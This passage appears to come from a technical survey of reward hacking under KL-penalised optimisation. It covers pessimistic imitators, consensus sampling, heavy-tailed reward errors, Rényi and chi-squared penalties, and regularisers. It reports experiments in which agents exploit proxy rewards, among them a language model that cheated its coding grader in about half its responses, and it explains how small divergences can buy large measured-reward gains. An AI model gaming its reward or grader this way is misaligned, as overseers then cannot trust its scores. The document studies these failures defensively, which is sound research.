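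With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can guarantee an event that the base model predicts in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher like this, so the agents probably departed further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation amplifies simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. It does not test whether more training data would help, since all the agents used the same base model. Nor does it show that high-reward policies are generally simple, because the best policy was simple as a result of this particular reward.

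### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, based on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It ranks hypotheses about the trusted person by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns it.

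Suppose the operator always pauses under one remaining hypothesis and continues half the time under another. The lowest probabilities are 0 for continuing and 0.5 for pausing. These add up to 0.5, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.5.

If the true hypothesis remains in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the trusted person. The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if its prior weight w satisfies α < δw. Bengio and colleagues' system for screening actions has the same condition. The imitator's probabilities can jump when a false hypothesis drops out, but this does not affect the guarantee.

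Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, so the probabilities shrink towards zero. However, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where catastrophe is possible, because every model might miss the same hypothesis.

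*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical method based on a similar idea. The method draws a response from one of k models, chosen at random. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects R responses in a row, it abstains. The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability of an unsafe output from the s safest models, even if the other models are malicious.

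In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. Long texts are harder because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same text, and the method then abstains almost every time.

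### Why total variation is a worse penalty

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would fail even with a perfect base policy. Suppose a trusted person chooses equally often among three responses with rewards 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and never uses an exploit with reward 1. If the limit is 0.1, the agent maximizes expected reward by moving 0.1 of probability from the worst response to the exploit, since this uses no more of the limit than moving it to the response worth 0.9. A KL penalty would keep the exploit's probability at zero.

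Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely than under the base policy. If maximising the reward is dangerous, every increase in probability goes to a dangerous action. A limit of 0.1 ensures that no event's probability rises by more than 0.1, but that still allows a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is far too high. A limit small enough to be safe would leave the agent almost no room to improve on the base policy.

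### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A KL limit can fail even with a perfect base policy if the measured reward occasionally contains huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies measured rewards of the form U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

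Suppose that under the base policy, the measured reward U exceeds x with probability x⁻² when x is large. An agent could raise the probability of rewards above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and otherwise behave as before. Its average measured reward would rise by more than 100, while its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.0017 nats. If it instead raised the probability of rewards above one billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁷, the average would still rise by more than 100, but the divergence would be only about 0.0000024 nats.

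Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average measured reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The formula for π* also fails, because Z is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum.

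With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the probability of exceeding x is exp(−x), raising the average by about 100 with the same method requires a divergence of about 100 nats, however high the threshold. Weakening the penalty can then improve the true value. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, π* at t = 0.5 raises the average measured reward by 4 and the average true value by 2, at a divergence of 4 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as t goes to zero.

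Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and the error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher measured reward then mostly finds large errors, and the average true value never grows beyond about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours values of V close to 1.)

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. These reward models therefore seem safe from the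 extreme failure, though a better search might find larger errors. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a few enormous scores can have the same practical effect.

### Stronger penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, this is

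(1/(α − 1)) log Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y)]^α,

which grows much faster when a policy makes a rare response far more likely. In the example with rewards above one million, the order-2 cost is about 9.2 nats instead of 0.0017, and it stays at 9.2 as the threshold rises. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in measured reward if the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails but not x⁻².

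They tested the penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one as a stand-in for true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the training rewards to powers of up to 10. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when the agent attacked a reward model with nonsensical token sequences, so the problem can arise without artificially inflated rewards. But the main comparisons used the same weight for every penalty, and a larger weight on KL might have delayed the collapse.

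Heavy-tailed errors remain a gap in the theory of KL penalties. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for agents whose models are slightly wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case for future work.

### Penalising the states an agent visits

In tasks with many steps, a small change in each action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. If these discounted frequencies are μ for the agent and μ₀ for the base policy,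 their penalty is the square root of

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

Suppose the measured and true rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions of the base policy. Let g and G be the agent's gains over the base policy in measured and true reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r.

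With a correlation of r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.25. If r is really 0.7, the guaranteed gain is 0.12, and at 0.6 it is zero. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the designer overestimates the correlation. It also holds however much the rewards differ in states that the base policy never visits, because visiting such a state makes χ² infinite.

The χ² penalty is much harsher than KL on rare events. Raising a probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.01 gives a KL divergence of only 0.63 nats but a √χ² of about 10¹³.

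Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in simulations where agents exploit the measured reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
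| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising differences from the base policy's actions prevented disaster in all four tasks but brought no real improvement over that policy in two of them. Penalising differences in visits did better in all four. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two approaches are equivalent, and the χ² penalty scored only slightly higher than the KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81). Identifying the best weights required the true reward, so a designer could not do it in practice, but the visit penalties also worked over a wider range of weights.

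Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to every true reward with the given correlation. Their bound is

G ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²),

which raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.25 to 0.28. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

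### When no penalty weight works

A penalty can separate good behaviour from exploitation only if the good behaviour is closer to the base policy or earns enough measured reward to make up for the distance. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small grid worlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. For each of ten training runs, they checked whether any weight on a visit penalty would make a policy trained on the true reward score higher than both the safe base policy and an exploitative one. With softmax policies, such a weight existed in every run of one task and in no run of the other three. With mostly deterministic policies and the √χ² penalty, it existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs across the four tasks. One of the failures was a tomato-watering task like the one in which Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded, so the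 result may depend heavily on the base policy.

Their alternative screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. The agent simulates further training with and without the experience, scores both resulting policies using its current value estimates, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. If these estimates are within ε of the true values, accepting an experience lowers the true value of the simulated policy by at most 2ε. In the four grid worlds and three robot simulations, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data free of exploitation, and it can't reject an exploit that its estimates already favour.

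Language models show the same tension between safety and improvement. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularisation cheated its grader in 49.8% of responses. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regulariser also suppressed the cheating but kept the gain in accuracy.

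In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead steer training towards regions where the reward is less sensitive to small changes in the model, and report better results than with a KL penalty. They also find that periodically replacing the base policy with the current one leads to regions where the reward model is more accurate. But these resets weaken the original guarantee. If each stage reaches its optimum, ten stages at t = 0.1 give the same policy as one stage at t = 0.01. Responses with zero base probability stay ruled out, but any other response can become up to about 10⁴³ times more likely, compared with about 22,000 times after a single stage at t = 0.1.
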